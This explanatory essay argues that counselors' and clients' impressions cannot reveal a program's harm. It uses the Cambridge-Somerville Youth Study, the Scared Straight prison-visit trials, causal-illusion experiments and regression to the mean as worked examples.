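# Why practitioner experience fails to reveal that a program causes harm

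## What a harmful program is, and the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Practitioner experience is what counselors, therapists, doctors, teachers and probation officers learn from the people they work with. It is the oldest test of whether a treatment or social program helps, and many programs never get any other. Researchers using stricter tests have sometimes found that a program's clients did worse than similar people left alone, even though the practitioners or the clients felt sure it had helped. Doctors call harm caused by a treatment *iatrogenic*, and criminologists now use the word for harm caused by social programs.

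A *program* is any organised attempt to improve people's lives or health, from a mentoring scheme to a course of drugs. Its effect on a client, the *program effect*, is the client's actual outcome minus the *counterfactual outcome*, which is how the same client would have fared over the same time without the program. The counterfactual outcome never happens. A program harms a client when the actual outcome is worse than the counterfactual one.

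The change a practitioner sees can be in the opposite direction from the program's effect. Suppose a boy skips 12 days of school in the year before he meets a counselor and 8 days in the year after. The counselor correctly sees an improvement of 4 days. But if the boy was growing out of truancy and would have skipped only 5 days without the program, the program caused 8 − 5 = 3 extra days of truancy. It harmed him even though his attendance improved. Similarly, the program helped a boy who went from 12 days to 15 if he would otherwise have skipped 20.

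Nobody can observe a single client's counterfactual outcome, such as the 5 in that example, but a *controlled evaluation* can estimate the average for a group. Researchers gather people who all qualify for the program and, ideally, assign them to it at random. The two groups should then be alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, so the average outcome of the untreated (control) group can stand in for what would have happened to the treated group without the program. Berleman (1980), in *Juvenile Delinquency Prevention Experiments*, a review for the US Department of Justice, contrasted this method with the usual evidence for such programs, which is *uncontrolled experience*: the accumulated impressions of staff and the testimony of clients. Berleman wrote that hard work may bias the people who offer this evidence, but that even an unbiased witness cannot know whether the same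 children would have fared differently without the service. He reviewed ten controlled experiments in preventing delinquency, and in nine of them the researchers concluded that their program had worked no better than leaving the children alone.

A controlled evaluation measures a program's average effect, which may hide a mix of clients helped and clients harmed. Two randomly assigned groups will also differ a little even if the program does nothing, so researchers ask how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they found. By convention, they call the gap statistically significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time. A gap that fails this test may still be real, but the study is too small to distinguish it from chance.

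### Directed friendship

The best-known case of a well-liked program with a bad result is the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which ran in two working-class cities next to Boston. Its founder, Richard Clarke Cabot, was a physician who taught clinical medicine and social ethics at Harvard. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) traces his motive to a study of men released from the Massachusetts Reformatory, 80% of whom had gone back to crime within 5 to 15 years. Cabot decided that reform came too late and that someone had to reach boys before their first arrest. Under his plan, which his staff called "directed friendship", a warm adult of good character would befriend a boy, stay with him for years and support his parents without replacing them.

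Schools, welfare agencies, churches and the police put forward 1,953 boys. Teachers were reluctant to name "bad" boys, according to Berleman, so the study also included "average" ones, which had the added benefit of not labeling the participants. The staff then paired boys who were similar in health, intelligence, home, neighborhood and other traits, until they had 325 pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get a counselor. Cabot had first planned to rely on matching, but he added the coin toss because he did not think matching was enough. The other boy in the pair got no special services, and the study's social workers were not allowed to work with him, as McCord (2009) noted.

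Eight boys entered the treatment group without a coin toss because the staff matched them after the program had begun. Another 40 boys, across both groups, were younger brothers who joined the first brother's group. In 1942, wartime shortages led the study to drop some boys along with their matches, leaving 253 pairs. Later researchers traced these 506 boys.

By May 1939 ten counselors were at work, each with about 32 boys. *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) reports that they visited on average twice a month for five and a half years. The friendships were less close in practice than Cabot's phrase suggests. In a sample of 60 cases cited by Berleman, counselors made about 34 visits with or on behalf of each boy in the first year, and saw the boy alone in only four of them. Much of the rest was work with families, schools and agencies. Over half of the boys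 had tutoring, more than 100 saw a doctor or psychiatrist through the program, and almost half went to summer camp. Counselors also took boys on trips, urged them to go to church and in 24 cases found them a foster home. *A Follow-up Report on the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* (McCord and McCord, 1959) notes that the program used many practices then common in welfare work.

The counselors wrote up each meeting in detail, often recording the conversation word for word, but they kept no such records on the control boys. Their notes included a great deal about the treated boys' families but not how similar boys fared without a counselor. To learn that, researchers had to use police, court and medical files, which covered both groups.

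### Four follow-ups

Researchers have followed up with the boys four times. The comparisons below come from the first three rounds. Counts up to 1948 cover the original 325 boys in each group, and later counts cover the 253 who remained.

| Date | Outcome | Treated | Control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–46 | Known to the Cambridge police | 114 | 101 | Berleman |
| 1938–46 | Two or more police contacts | 65 | 52 | Berleman |
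| 1948 | Appeared in court | 96 | 92 | Welsh and colleagues |
| 1948 | Sent to a juvenile institution | 23 | 22 | Welsh and colleagues |
| 1948 | Sent to an institution for older offenders | 8 | 15 | Welsh and colleagues |
| 1956 | Convicted of a serious crime | 107 | 95 | Welsh and colleagues |
| 1956 | Total convictions | 315 | 344 | Welsh and colleagues |
| 1979 | At least one seriously bad outcome | 42% | 32% | McCord |

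Edwin Powers, who had been a counselor and then the study's director, and Helen Witmer carried out the first follow-up in 1948, three years after the program closed. Nearly equal numbers of treated and control boys had appeared in court. Berleman gives 246 offences for the treated boys and 218 for the controls, while Welsh and colleagues give 264 and 216. Welsh and colleagues report that neither the number of boys in court nor the number of offences differed significantly, and the staff concluded that the counselors had been "no more effective than the usual forces in a community". The staff also suggested that the program might have curbed the more serious stages of delinquency, because 8 treated boys had been in institutions for older offenders, compared with 15 controls, but these numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

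William and Joan McCord compared the groups again in 1956, when the participants were between 22 and 30, and still found no significant difference in crime or alcoholism. More of the treated men had been convicted of a serious crime, but the treated group had fewer convictions overall.

A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that a program had no effect. If one ignores the pairing and compares the men as two groups, the 1956 figures for serious crime are compatible with anything from about 4 percentage points fewer offenders among the treated men to about 13 points more. That range excludes a large benefit but not a moderate harm, so the third follow-up did not contradict the first two.

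Joan McCord ran that third follow-up alone between 1975 and 1979, when the men were in middle age. She and her assistants found 494 of the 506 men by searching court, hospital, alcoholism and death records, and got interviews or questionnaires from about two thirds of them. *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978) reported that the treated men had done worse than the untreated men. Among men with at least one conviction, the treated were significantly more likely to have two or more. The treated men were also more likely to show symptoms of alcoholism or signs of mental illness, to have a stress-related disease such as high blood pressure or heart trouble, and to have died before age 35. They had less prestigious jobs and found them less satisfying.

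In her 1981 analysis, McCord combined the most serious of these. She counted a man as having a bad outcome if a court had convicted him of a serious ("index") crime, if he had died before 35, or if doctors had diagnosed alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. That was true of 42% of the treated group and 32% of the controls. Among the 253 treated men, the difference amounts to about 25 additional bad outcomes, or one for every ten men. The comparison shows only the net effect, so the program could have harmed 25 men and helped none, or harmed 50 and helped 25.

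McCord first suggested that the program did harm because the counselors had raised the boys' expectations without giving them the means to meet them, which left the boys disillusioned. Later she and others came to favor a different explanation, that boys in the program may have learned bad habits from one another at summer camps. She found that the harm seemed to be largely among the boys who had gone. That evidence is weaker than the main result, since counselors chose who went to camp and may have sent the boys who were already in the most trouble.

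The fourth follow-up began in 2016 under Brandon Welsh and has so far dealt with deaths. Welsh and three colleagues published its results in 2019 in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*. By then the men would have been between 84 and 92. Using 235 complete pairs, the researchers found no significant difference between the treated men and the controls in how many had died, how many had died before 40, age at death, or whether the cause was natural. Among the men whom the team could trace, roughly 93% of the treated men and 90% of the controls had died. Northeastern University's news report gave a wider gap, about 91% against 85%, but those percentages seem to take all 253 men in each group as the base, including the 5 treated men and 13 controls who were missing.

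### How solid the finding of harm is

The mortality result removes, or at least casts serious doubt on, one item on McCord's list. The more informative finding is that the groups did not differ in deaths before 40, the same stretch of life in which McCord had found a difference. The nearly equal numbers of deaths by about age 90 mean little, since almost everyone has died by then. Welsh has suggested that the excess of early deaths "might have been a singular event". Farrington and Hawkins, in a 2019 comment that Welsh and colleagues cite, thought that the earlier effects may have been rather weak. Neither point addresses crime, drinking or mental illness, on which the fourth follow-up has so far reported nothing.

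The finding on repeat offending has a different problem. It compares only men who had committed at least one crime, and the coin toss doesn't ensure that the offenders in the two groups were otherwise alike. Suppose each group had 100 boys, and 40 of the controls offended, 20 of them more than once. Half of the control offenders would be repeaters. If the program kept ten boys who would have offended once from offending at all, and changed nothing else, 30 treated boys would offend, 20 of them more than once. Two thirds of the treated offenders would then be repeaters, so they would look worse than the control offenders even though the program had helped ten boys and harmed none.

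This objection is right about the statistic, but it requires the treated group to have had fewer offenders, and it did not. By 1946 more treated boys than controls were known to the police, and by 1956 more had been convicted of a serious crime. Among all the boys, offenders or not, 65 treated boys and 52 controls had repeat contacts with the police. Chance alone would produce such a gap a little less than one time in five, so it proves nothing by itself. But it is in the same direction as McCord's result, and it comes from thirty years earlier and doesn't rely on the faulty comparison.

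Welsh and colleagues also point out that the men had been matched in pairs, but McCord's 1978 paper analysed them as two groups, for reasons nobody now knows. Twenty-six men were missing from the analysis. If the missing treated men differed from the missing controls, the comparison would be biased, and analysing only complete pairs would have guarded against that. Two facts answer this concern fairly well. The missing men were almost evenly split, 12 treated and 14 controls, and when McCord analysed 241 complete pairs in 1981, she still found the treated men worse off.

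Gottfredson made a point in 2010 that is harder to dismiss, though Welsh and colleagues mention it only in a footnote. Using the original data, she compared the two groups as they were before the program and found small differences that favored the controls on 19 of 20 variables. If the variables were independent, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 25,000 tries. They are surely not independent, since a boy from a chaotic home will tend to score badly on several at once, so the true probability is much higher. Welsh and colleagues also report that no single difference was significant across a wide range of traits. Still, the treated boys seem to have started at a slight disadvantage on traits that predict trouble, so some of the ten-point gap may have existed before the program, though how much is unclear.

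McCord also examined many outcomes, and with enough comparisons some will pass the five-in-a-hundred test by luck. But according to Northeastern University's page on the study, the treated group did better on no outcome, whereas luck would be expected to scatter results in both directions. McCord's son, the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, went further in Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*. He recalled that the treated men did significantly worse on all seven main measures, including satisfaction with their marriages, which the Northeastern page does not list among the harms. He also mentioned a dose effect, with more damage the longer a boy had stayed. That would be strong evidence if chance had set the length of service, but from 1941 the counselors began to close the cases of boys who seemed to need little help, so the boys who stayed longest would tend to be the more difficult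 ones. Comparing each long-treated boy with his own matched control would largely get around this problem.

The evidence that the program failed to help is much stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Four rounds of research over seventy years have found no credible lasting benefit, apart from those few commitments to adult institutions in 1948. The harm in middle age is more likely real than not, because it held up in the paired analysis, but its size is uncertain and the early deaths may not be part of it. A full account of the men's lifetime offending would help to settle the matter, and Welsh and colleagues reported in 2022 that this work was under way.

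### What the participants and the staff believed

In the abstract of her 1978 paper, McCord wrote that the program had helped the treated men, judging by their own opinions of it, but had hurt them, judging by the comparison with the controls. About two thirds of the treated men felt that the project had been helpful and had improved their lives, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995), a secondhand source that agrees with McCord's summary. Most remembered their counselors fondly. Richard Parente, the research assistant who tracked down many of them, told Freakonomics Radio that men praised their counselors without being asked. He recalled remarks such as "I would've gone to prison," and said that some men credited the counselors with making them better people.

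The counselors had encouraging signs of their own. When the staff assessed the boys' response to the program in 1940, they judged only 22 of 322 to be unwilling or uncooperative. Only one family had refused outright to take part. These figures measure how the program was received, not whether it helped the boys. Someone who makes the visits can easily confuse the two, because a boy who is glad to see his counselor seems to be benefiting.

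Cabot too had been convinced that his program would work, although he paid for a way to test it, which eventually showed that it did not. Joan McCord had also been convinced, and her son remembers that she turned to the new university computers in the 1970s expecting to find benefits that earlier researchers had missed. Northeastern University's *This researcher faced pushback* recounts that her result met resistance, but she was the first to doubt it. She assumed that she had made a mistake and redid the whole analysis from scratch.

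The dispute over the harm has limited bearing on what experience can reveal. On the most generous reading of the evidence, the program had no effect, yet two thirds of the men believed that it had improved their lives. The man who was sure that he would have gone to prison without the program had no way to know that, and neither did his counselor. The closest evidence came from the records of the boys who had no counselor. By 1956, courts had convicted 95 of those 253 boys of a serious crime, and the other 158 had avoided such a conviction without the program.

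## The missing comparison with what would have happened anyway

By 1956, 58% of the treated boys in the Cambridge-Somerville study (146 of 253) had avoided a conviction for serious crime, compared with 62% of the boys without a counselor. Without that comparison, a counselor might reasonably have been proud of the 58%.

A success rate can mislead in this way because the change that a practitioner observes is the sum of two parts:

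*observed change = program effect + change that would have come anyway*

If a client's outcome is A before the program and B after it, and would have been C without it, then B − A = (B − C) + (C − A), where B − C is the program's effect and C − A is the change that would have happened anyway. For the truant boy whose skipped days fell from 12 to 8, but would have fallen to 5 anyway, this gives −4 = 3 + (−7). The counselor sees the −4, but however carefully he counts, he can't work out the 3 from it, because many pairs of numbers add up to −4. The change that would have happened anyway is often a large improvement, since people tend to enter programs at a bad moment and many problems pass.

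Suppose that 100 clients go through a program and 60 improve, but 70 would have improved without it. The practitioner sees most clients get better, even though the program has reduced the number who improve by ten. At least ten of the 40 clients who did not improve would have done so without the program, but nothing distinguishes them from the others. The number is higher than ten if the program also helped some clients who would not have improved without it.

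A success rate sets wide limits on a program's effect. If 60% of clients improve, the effect is +60 percentage points if nobody would have improved without the program, and −40 if everybody would have. A program with a 94% success rate can have prevented at most 6% of its clients from improving, but it may have helped nobody.

Lilienfeld (2007) pointed out in *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm* that failures are as hard to interpret as successes. Estimates of the share of clients who are worse off after psychotherapy often fall between 3% and 10%, and a survey of 12 leading researchers found strong agreement that about 10% get worse "as a result of therapy". But these figures include clients who would have got worse anyway, and leave out those who improved less than they would have without therapy.

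### The empty row

The example of the 100 clients fits in a table with two rows and two columns, with a letter for each cell:

| | Improved | Did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| With the program | 60 (a) | 40 (b) |
| Without the program | 70 (c) | 30 (d) |

Psychologists who study how people learn about causes summarise such a table with Δp ("delta-p"), the success rate with the program minus the success rate without it. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* (Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey, 2019) gives the formula as Δp = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d). Here, Δp is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10.

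Ordinary practice fills only the top row, because everyone the practitioner sees gets the program. The people in the bottom row never came, so nobody in the office hears how they are doing. Over a longer career, the practitioner can estimate the 60% improvement rate more precisely, but cells c and d are still empty even after 1,000 clients.

Even people who can see what happens both with and without an action often misjudge its effect. In a classic experiment that Chow and colleagues describe, Alloy and Abramson asked people how much control a button gave them over a green light. When the button did nothing, people were more likely to overestimate their control if the light came on often than if it rarely did. Psychologists call this the *outcome-density* bias.

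Chow and colleagues used a medical version of the task. They showed 112 people, with an average age of 22, a series of imaginary patients with a serious illness. Some patients took a drug called Cloveritol and others got no treatment. Each patient's recovery appeared as a score between 0 (no improvement) and 100 (full recovery), and the drug had no effect on it. For half of the participants, 80% of the patients had high scores, and for the other half, 80% had low scores. Within each half, some participants saw only scores of exactly 20 or 80, while others saw scores scattered around those values, which made four groups of 28 people. Participants rated the drug on a scale from −100 (harmful) through 0 (useless) to +100 (helpful), and the right answer was 0. Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute (2020) note in *Are the symptoms really remitting?* that people in studies of this sort tend to rate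 an ineffective treatment more highly when recovery is common.

Much of the bias seems to come from cell a, the patients who take the drug and recover, because people find these recoveries particularly impressive. Suppose that 40 patients take a useless drug and 40 do not. If 80% of each group recover, 32 people take the drug and get better. If 20% of each group recover, only 8 do. The difference in recovery rates between the groups (Δp) is zero either way, but cell a is four times as large in the first case.

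Treating more of the patients also strengthens the illusion. In another experiment that Chow and colleagues describe, participants could give patients two imaginary drugs, one with a side effect and one without. They gave the drug without the side effect more often, and participants who gave a drug more often tended to think it was more effective. A practitioner who treats every client is the extreme case.

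More experience of the same kind does not seem to help either. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* describes an experiment in which one group saw 48 cases and another saw 288 before judging a cause that had no effect. The researchers found moderate evidence that the extra cases made no difference to the illusion that the cause worked.

These experiments are an imperfect model of practice. The participants had no stake in the imaginary drug, unlike a counselor who has built her career on a program. The causes were also useless rather than harmful. Chow and colleagues note that people are generally sensitive to real effects in either direction when they can see both rows of the table, so the experiments don't show that practitioners would overlook a harm if they had that information. They do show that frequent recovery is persuasive in itself, even to people who have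 just watched untreated patients recover equally often, a comparison practitioners usually lack.

### Scared Straight

In the mid-1970s the Lifers' Group, made up of men serving life sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey, began inviting teenagers in to frighten them out of crime. A visit included a session of about three hours in which the prisoners confronted the teenagers and described prison life, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. The theory was that seeing what prison was like would deter teenagers from doing anything that could send them there.

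The television documentary *Scared Straight!* (1978) made the program famous. It followed 17 delinquents and reported that 16 had stayed within the law for three months after their visit, a success rate of 94%. Other success rates given in the film were between 80% and 90%. The film had no comparison group. *'Scared Straight' and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reports that more than 30 states soon copied the program. A follow-up film in 1999, which also had no comparison group, reported that 10 of 12 teenagers had gone three months without offending.

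The criminologist James Finckenauer was already testing the New Jersey program when the documentary came out. He planned to take about 100 teenagers whom agencies had picked for a visit and randomly assign 50 to go and 50 to stay away (Finckenauer, 1979, *Juvenile Awareness Project*). He ended up with 46 who went and 35 who did not, and he checked their juvenile court records at least six months later. Of those who went, 19 (41%) had a new offence, compared with 4 (11%) of those who stayed away.

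The claimed success rate of 80–90% was therefore about the same as the rate among New Jersey teenagers who did not visit. It also depended on whom the agencies sent, because most programs will have a good success rate with teenagers who have never been in trouble. Finckenauer found that 41% of the visitors had no earlier record, although many people believed all of them were delinquents.

The experiment had a serious fault, which was that some agencies did not follow the random assignment. Accounts differ on how many: Petrosino and colleagues say in one place that three of eleven agencies got it wrong and in another that six did, while Finckenauer's own report mentions only nine agencies. The visitors were more likely than the controls to have a prior record (59% against 40%). Separating the teenagers by prior record gives these results:

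| | Visitors who offended | Controls who offended |
|---|---|---|
| No prior record | 6 of 19 (32%) | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| Prior record | 13 of 27 (48%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The visitors did worse in both rows, so the difference in records can't explain the whole result. If the controls had included the same mix of teenagers as the visitors, about 15% of them would have offended instead of 11%, which would narrow the 30-point gap by only 3 or 4 points. But when Finckenauer looked only at the agencies that had followed the rules, 31% of the visitors and 17% of the controls had offended, a gap of 14 points. The agencies that broke the rules may have sent the teenagers who worried them most, for reasons that did not appear in court files. With so few cases, the smaller gap could also be due to chance.

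Fortunately, the case against these visits doesn't depend on New Jersey. Petrosino and colleagues found nine randomised or nearly randomised trials of prison visits, with 946 young people in eight states. Seven of the trials reported how many in each group had reoffended at the first follow-up:

| Trial | First follow-up | Visitors who reoffended | Controls who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 6 months | 12 of 28 (43%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
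| Michigan, 1979 | 3 months | 27 of 137 (20%) | 17 of 90 (19%) |
| Illinois, 1979 | 5–15 months | 16 of 94 (17%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |
| Virginia, 1981 | 6 months | 16 of 39 (41%) | 16 of 41 (39%) |
| Texas, 1981 | 6 months | 14 of 39 (36%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 6 months | 19 of 46 (41%) | 4 of 35 (11%) |
| California, 1983 | 12 months | 43 of 53 (81%) | 37 of 55 (67%) |

The visitors did worse in all seven trials, although in two the difference was tiny. Petrosino and colleagues combined the trials and found that the visits multiplied the odds of reoffending (the number who reoffend divided by the number who do not) by about 1.68, with a plausible range (the 95% confidence interval) of 1.20 to 2.36. In the control groups taken together, 27% reoffended. Visits would raise that to about 39%, or to between 31% and 47% across the range.

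The Illinois trial shows how a program can have an excellent record and still do harm. The participants, their parents and their teachers unanimously supported the prison visits, and the prisoners were enthusiastic. Of the teenagers who went, 83% had no further contact with the police, which is as good as many of the figures in the documentary. Of those who did not go, 88% had no further contact. This difference is too small to be significant by itself, but nobody involved in the visits could have seen a difference of any size. In California, the visitors' attitudes compared favorably with the controls' on all eight measures, yet more of the visitors were arrested.

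The untreated teenagers' success rates ranged from 33% in California to 89% in New Jersey. The trials differed in how long they followed people, what counted as reoffending and how much trouble the teenagers had been in before. A program could move its success rate from one end of that range to the other by changing its clients or its definition of success, without becoming any better or worse for anyone.

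There are reasons for caution about the pooled result. The trials were small, most reports give little detail about how the researchers assigned people, and the most recent dates from 1992. Without New Jersey, the odds ratio falls to 1.47, with a range of 1.03 to 2.11, which barely excludes 1, the value for no effect. The other two trials found no effect on crime. In Texas, the visitors did better than the controls by their own account but worse in court records. In Virginia, the results favored the visitors after nine months, but by then 42% of the participants had dropped out. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice registry, rated the evidence on Scared Straight as inconclusive in 2012. It considered only programs close to the New Jersey original and relied on whether individual trials were significant, a demanding test for trials this small.

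In a 1980 thesis described by Petrosino and colleagues, Langer even reached a favorable conclusion about the Rahway program by comparing visitors with matched teenagers who had not visited. The groups did not differ after ten months, but after an average of 22 months the teenagers who had not visited were significantly more delinquent. That result deserves less weight than the randomised trials, because matching can only balance traits the researcher knows about. The visits probably increased offending, though by an uncertain amount. It is much clearer that they did not produce the large benefit suggested by the documentary's success rates.

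### The comparison in memory

Staff at several prisons have written to Petrosino and colleagues to argue that the research does not apply to their own program. One version of that argument is that experienced practitioners know more than their own success rate. They remember clients from before the program began and know how their colleagues' clients are doing, so they may feel that they can estimate from memory how clients do without the program. This could help in principle, because in laboratory tasks, people who have first learned to expect a high rate of recovery form a weaker illusion that a useless treatment works.

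The difficulty is that the remembered clients have to be a good guide to how the present ones would have fared. Suppose that a probation officer remembers 100 clients from before a new program, of whom 50 stayed out of trouble. Since the program started, 60 of 100 have done so. She concludes that it helps. But the program's good name has led the courts to send her milder cases:

| | Earlier clients, no program | New clients, with the program | The same new clients, without it |
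|---|---|---|---|
| First offenders | 20 of 25 (80%) | 52 of 75 (69%) | 60 of 75 (80%) |
| Repeat offenders | 30 of 75 (40%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| All clients | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The program made things worse for both kinds of client, yet the overall success rate rose by ten points. The apparent gain is again the program effect (−10) plus the rise in how many would have succeeded anyway (+20). The officer could have found the problem by keeping records and comparing first offenders only with other first offenders. That works only if she knows which trait has changed and has recorded it, so it fails if the courts have started to send people who are more motivated or have steadier families and nothing in the file shows it.

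Changes outside the program can produce the same error even if the clients stay the same. If youth crime falls across the whole city, or the police stop recording minor offences, the number who would have stayed out of trouble anyway might rise from 50 to 70. The officer would still see 60 successes and make the same mistake.

Practitioners can trust a remembered comparison when the program's effect is much larger than any plausible change in the clients or in outside conditions. If only 10 of the officer's 100 new clients had stayed out of trouble, compared with 50 of the earlier ones, a shift in referrals would be unlikely to explain the drop, especially if she knew that her new clients were the milder cases. Most of the prison-visit trials found far smaller effects. An increase in reoffending of 5 or 10 percentage points is serious, but a modest change in referrals could hide it.

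The officer can compare her clients with her colleagues' clients, who live through the same period, but the groups may differ because someone decided who would go to which practitioner. If she takes the clients who seem ready to change and a colleague gets the rest, hers will do better even if her program does some harm. If she takes the hardest cases, a good program can look harmful. If all her colleagues have adopted the program too, their clients only add to the top row.

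The comparison becomes much fairer when something unrelated to the clients' prospects decides who enters the program. In the Mississippi trial of prison visits, the researchers numbered the court's files and sent the teenagers with odd numbers to the program. A probation office could do much the same with a waiting list or a rota. The staff would then have a real comparison group, provided they followed up the people who did not get the program as carefully as those who did.

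## Regression to the mean and natural recovery

People whose troubles come and go usually get help when things are at their worst, and after that they are most likely to improve. Much of this improvement is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of people picked for an extreme measurement to score nearer the average the next time, whatever anyone does for them. In *Primer on Regression Artifacts*, Campbell and Kenny (1999) describe it more broadly, saying that someone who is extreme on one variable is unlikely to be as extreme on another. The size of the effect, and so how much harm it would hide, can be calculated with simple algebra.

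### Where the formula comes from

On a questionnaire where a higher score means more distress, a client's score is the sum of a stable part (her usual level of distress) and a passing part (the effect of a bad week, a poor night's sleep or a carelessly ticked box). We assume that the passing part averages zero across everyone and that its value one month is unrelated to its value the next.

People can score very high on a distress questionnaire because they are usually distressed, because they are having a bad week, or both. A group of high scorers will therefore tend to have higher usual distress than average and to be having a worse week than usual. When they answer again a month later, their usual distress is the same but their week is, on average, an ordinary one, so the group's score falls by the average amount that the first week had added. OnlineStatBook's *Regression Toward the Mean*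 makes the same argument about skill and luck, and notes that the more luck matters, the larger the regression.

To find the amount, measure how much people differ on each part by its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose that the stable part has a variance of 60 and the passing part 40, so the scores have a variance of 100. The stable part accounts for 60% of the variance, and on average it also accounts for 60% of a person's distance from the mean. The correlation between the two months' scores is the same number, 60/100 = 0.6, because the stable part is all that the two scores have in common. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the first score predicts the second perfectly, and 0 that it is no guide at all.) If scores are as spread out the second time as the first, then:

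*expected second score = mean + correlation × (first score − mean)*

This prediction is exact if both parts follow a bell curve, and otherwise it is the best straight-line prediction. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) pointed out in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that, when the variances are equal, the second scores regress if and only if the correlation is below 1. So regression needs no special cause, and any measure that is not perfectly repeatable will show it.

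### How much harm it can hide

Suppose the mean on the distress scale is 50, the correlation between successive scores is 0.6, and a practitioner enrols clients who score 70. With no help at all, their expected score next time is 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 62. Of the 20 points above the mean, 12 were stable and 8 were temporary.

Now suppose the program adds 3 points of distress. The clients then average 65, and the practitioner sees a 5-point improvement, but they would have improved by 8 points without the program. In the earlier identity, this is −5 = 3 + (−8).

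Most individual clients will improve too. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 84 of every 100 people who start at 70 would score lower next time if left alone, compared with about 73 in the harmful program. A practitioner who sees nearly three quarters of his clients get better has little reason to suspect that the program is harming them.

The less repeatable the measure, the more harm regression can hide. For clients who enrol at 70:

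| Correlation between first and second scores | Expected second score with no help | Added distress that would leave the average unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 68 | 2 points |
| 0.6 | 62 | 8 points |
| 0.3 | 56 | 14 points |

Checking earlier records can make the mistake more convincing. Regression to the mean works in both directions in time, so people picked for scoring 70 this month probably scored about 62 last month as well. Their average would go from 62 to 70, then to 65 after the harmful program, so the group would seem to have been getting worse until the program began and then to have improved.

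A careful practitioner might try to correct for regression. If he knows the mean and the correlation, he can calculate that his clients should have averaged 62, and suspect that the program is hurting them when they average 65. But he has to use the mean of the population his clients come from. If they come from a group with long-standing problems whose average is 60, the expected score is 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 66, and a result of 65 suggests that the program helps slightly. Published norms for a questionnaire may not describe the people who come to his office, and a ten-point error in the mean is enough to make a harmful program look helpful.

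### Why clients arrive at a low point, and why they recover

People usually book a therapist when they have stopped coping. Referral and admission decisions also select people at bad times. Courts refer teenagers after an arrest, schools refer pupils after a run of absences, and clinics admit patients whose scores are above a cut-off. People who turn to an AI system for advice at a low point select themselves in much the same way. A reader commenting on the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Psychotherapy Appears To Work (Even When It Doesn’t)* explains that patients' illnesses follow different courses but are all near a peak at intake. Afterwards the courses diverge and average severity falls.

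Staff also choose when to end treatment. Suppose a client's usual level on the harmful program is 65, and the clinic discharges people as recovered the first time they score 55 or less. If the temporary part of her score varies as much as in the example and she is tested once a month, she has about a 44% chance of scoring 55 or less within ten months without any lasting change. If she does, her file will show a drop from 70 to 55 or less. Her next score would probably have been around 65, but the clinic no longer tests her.

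Regression overlaps with *natural recovery*, which is real improvement that would have come without the program, and the two are easy to confuse. If the temporary part of a client's high score came from a careless answer, her later score falls although she feels no different, which is regression without recovery. If it came from a week of real misery after a breakup, the later fall is both regression and recovery. When a depression lifts after a year, that is natural recovery too, but the simple model above doesn't cover it because the stable part of the score has changed. In that model, all the improvement also appears by the second measurement. In practice, bad spells fade gradually, so regression may continue for months and look like steady progress in treatment.

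*Maturation* is change in clients that comes with the passage of time, such as growing out of truancy. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, treat it and regression as separate rival explanations for a before-and-after change. Maturation shifts the population average, whereas regression alone does not, because people who were unusually well get worse while people who were unusually unwell get better. If mean distress in an age group falls from 50 to 46 over a year, and people keep on average 0.6 of their distance from the mean, clients who enrolled at 70 should reach 46 + 0.6 × 20 = 58 without help. A program that adds 3 points of distress would leave them at 61, and the practitioner would see a nine-point improvement.

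Placebo effects come from expecting to get better and need a treatment of some kind, whereas regression and natural recovery happen without one. If the controls get nothing, any placebo effect counts as part of the program effect, but if they get a dummy pill, it occurs in both groups and cancels out of the comparison. The improvement of patients on dummy pills includes regression and natural recovery as well as any placebo effect.

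Researchers disagree about how often people recover without therapy. In 1952, the psychologist Hans Eysenck examined 19 studies with more than 7,000 cases and concluded that roughly two thirds of neurotic patients recover or improve markedly within about two years, whether or not they have psychotherapy. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues think this is too high, though they agree that a fair number of people get better on their own. A reader's comment cites a reanalysis that put the figure at 43%, and adds that patients in therapy improved within about two months while untreated patients took two years to change as much. If that is right, therapy speeds recovery considerably, a benefit that Eysenck's two-year figures would miss. But even at the lower figure, a therapist whose method prevented some recoveries would see many patients get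 better.

The same article repeats an estimate that 15% of patients improve between the first phone call and the first session. It gives this as an example of the excitement of starting therapy, but regression would produce the same pattern, since people tend to phone on bad days. Whatever the mix of excitement and regression, these patients improve before therapy begins, but a therapist who measures progress from the phone call will count them among her successes.

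### How people misread it

The best-known example comes from a flight school where instructors had followed psychologists' advice to praise each well-executed maneuver. After some experience, the instructors objected that praise made pilots worse, because a pilot praised highly for a difficult maneuver usually did less well on the next try. Kahneman and Tversky agreed that pilots did worse after praise but attributed the decline to regression to the mean. A pilot's performance varies from one attempt to the next and improves only slowly, so he will usually do worse after an exceptionally good maneuver, whatever the instructor says.

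The instructors could have had the same experience whether praise helped, did harm or made no difference. They could have found out which by sometimes withholding praise after an excellent maneuver and comparing the next maneuvers with those that followed praise. In a later version of the story, which Decision Science News quotes, the instructors had also scolded pilots after poor landings and seen them improve, and they concluded that punishment works better than reward.

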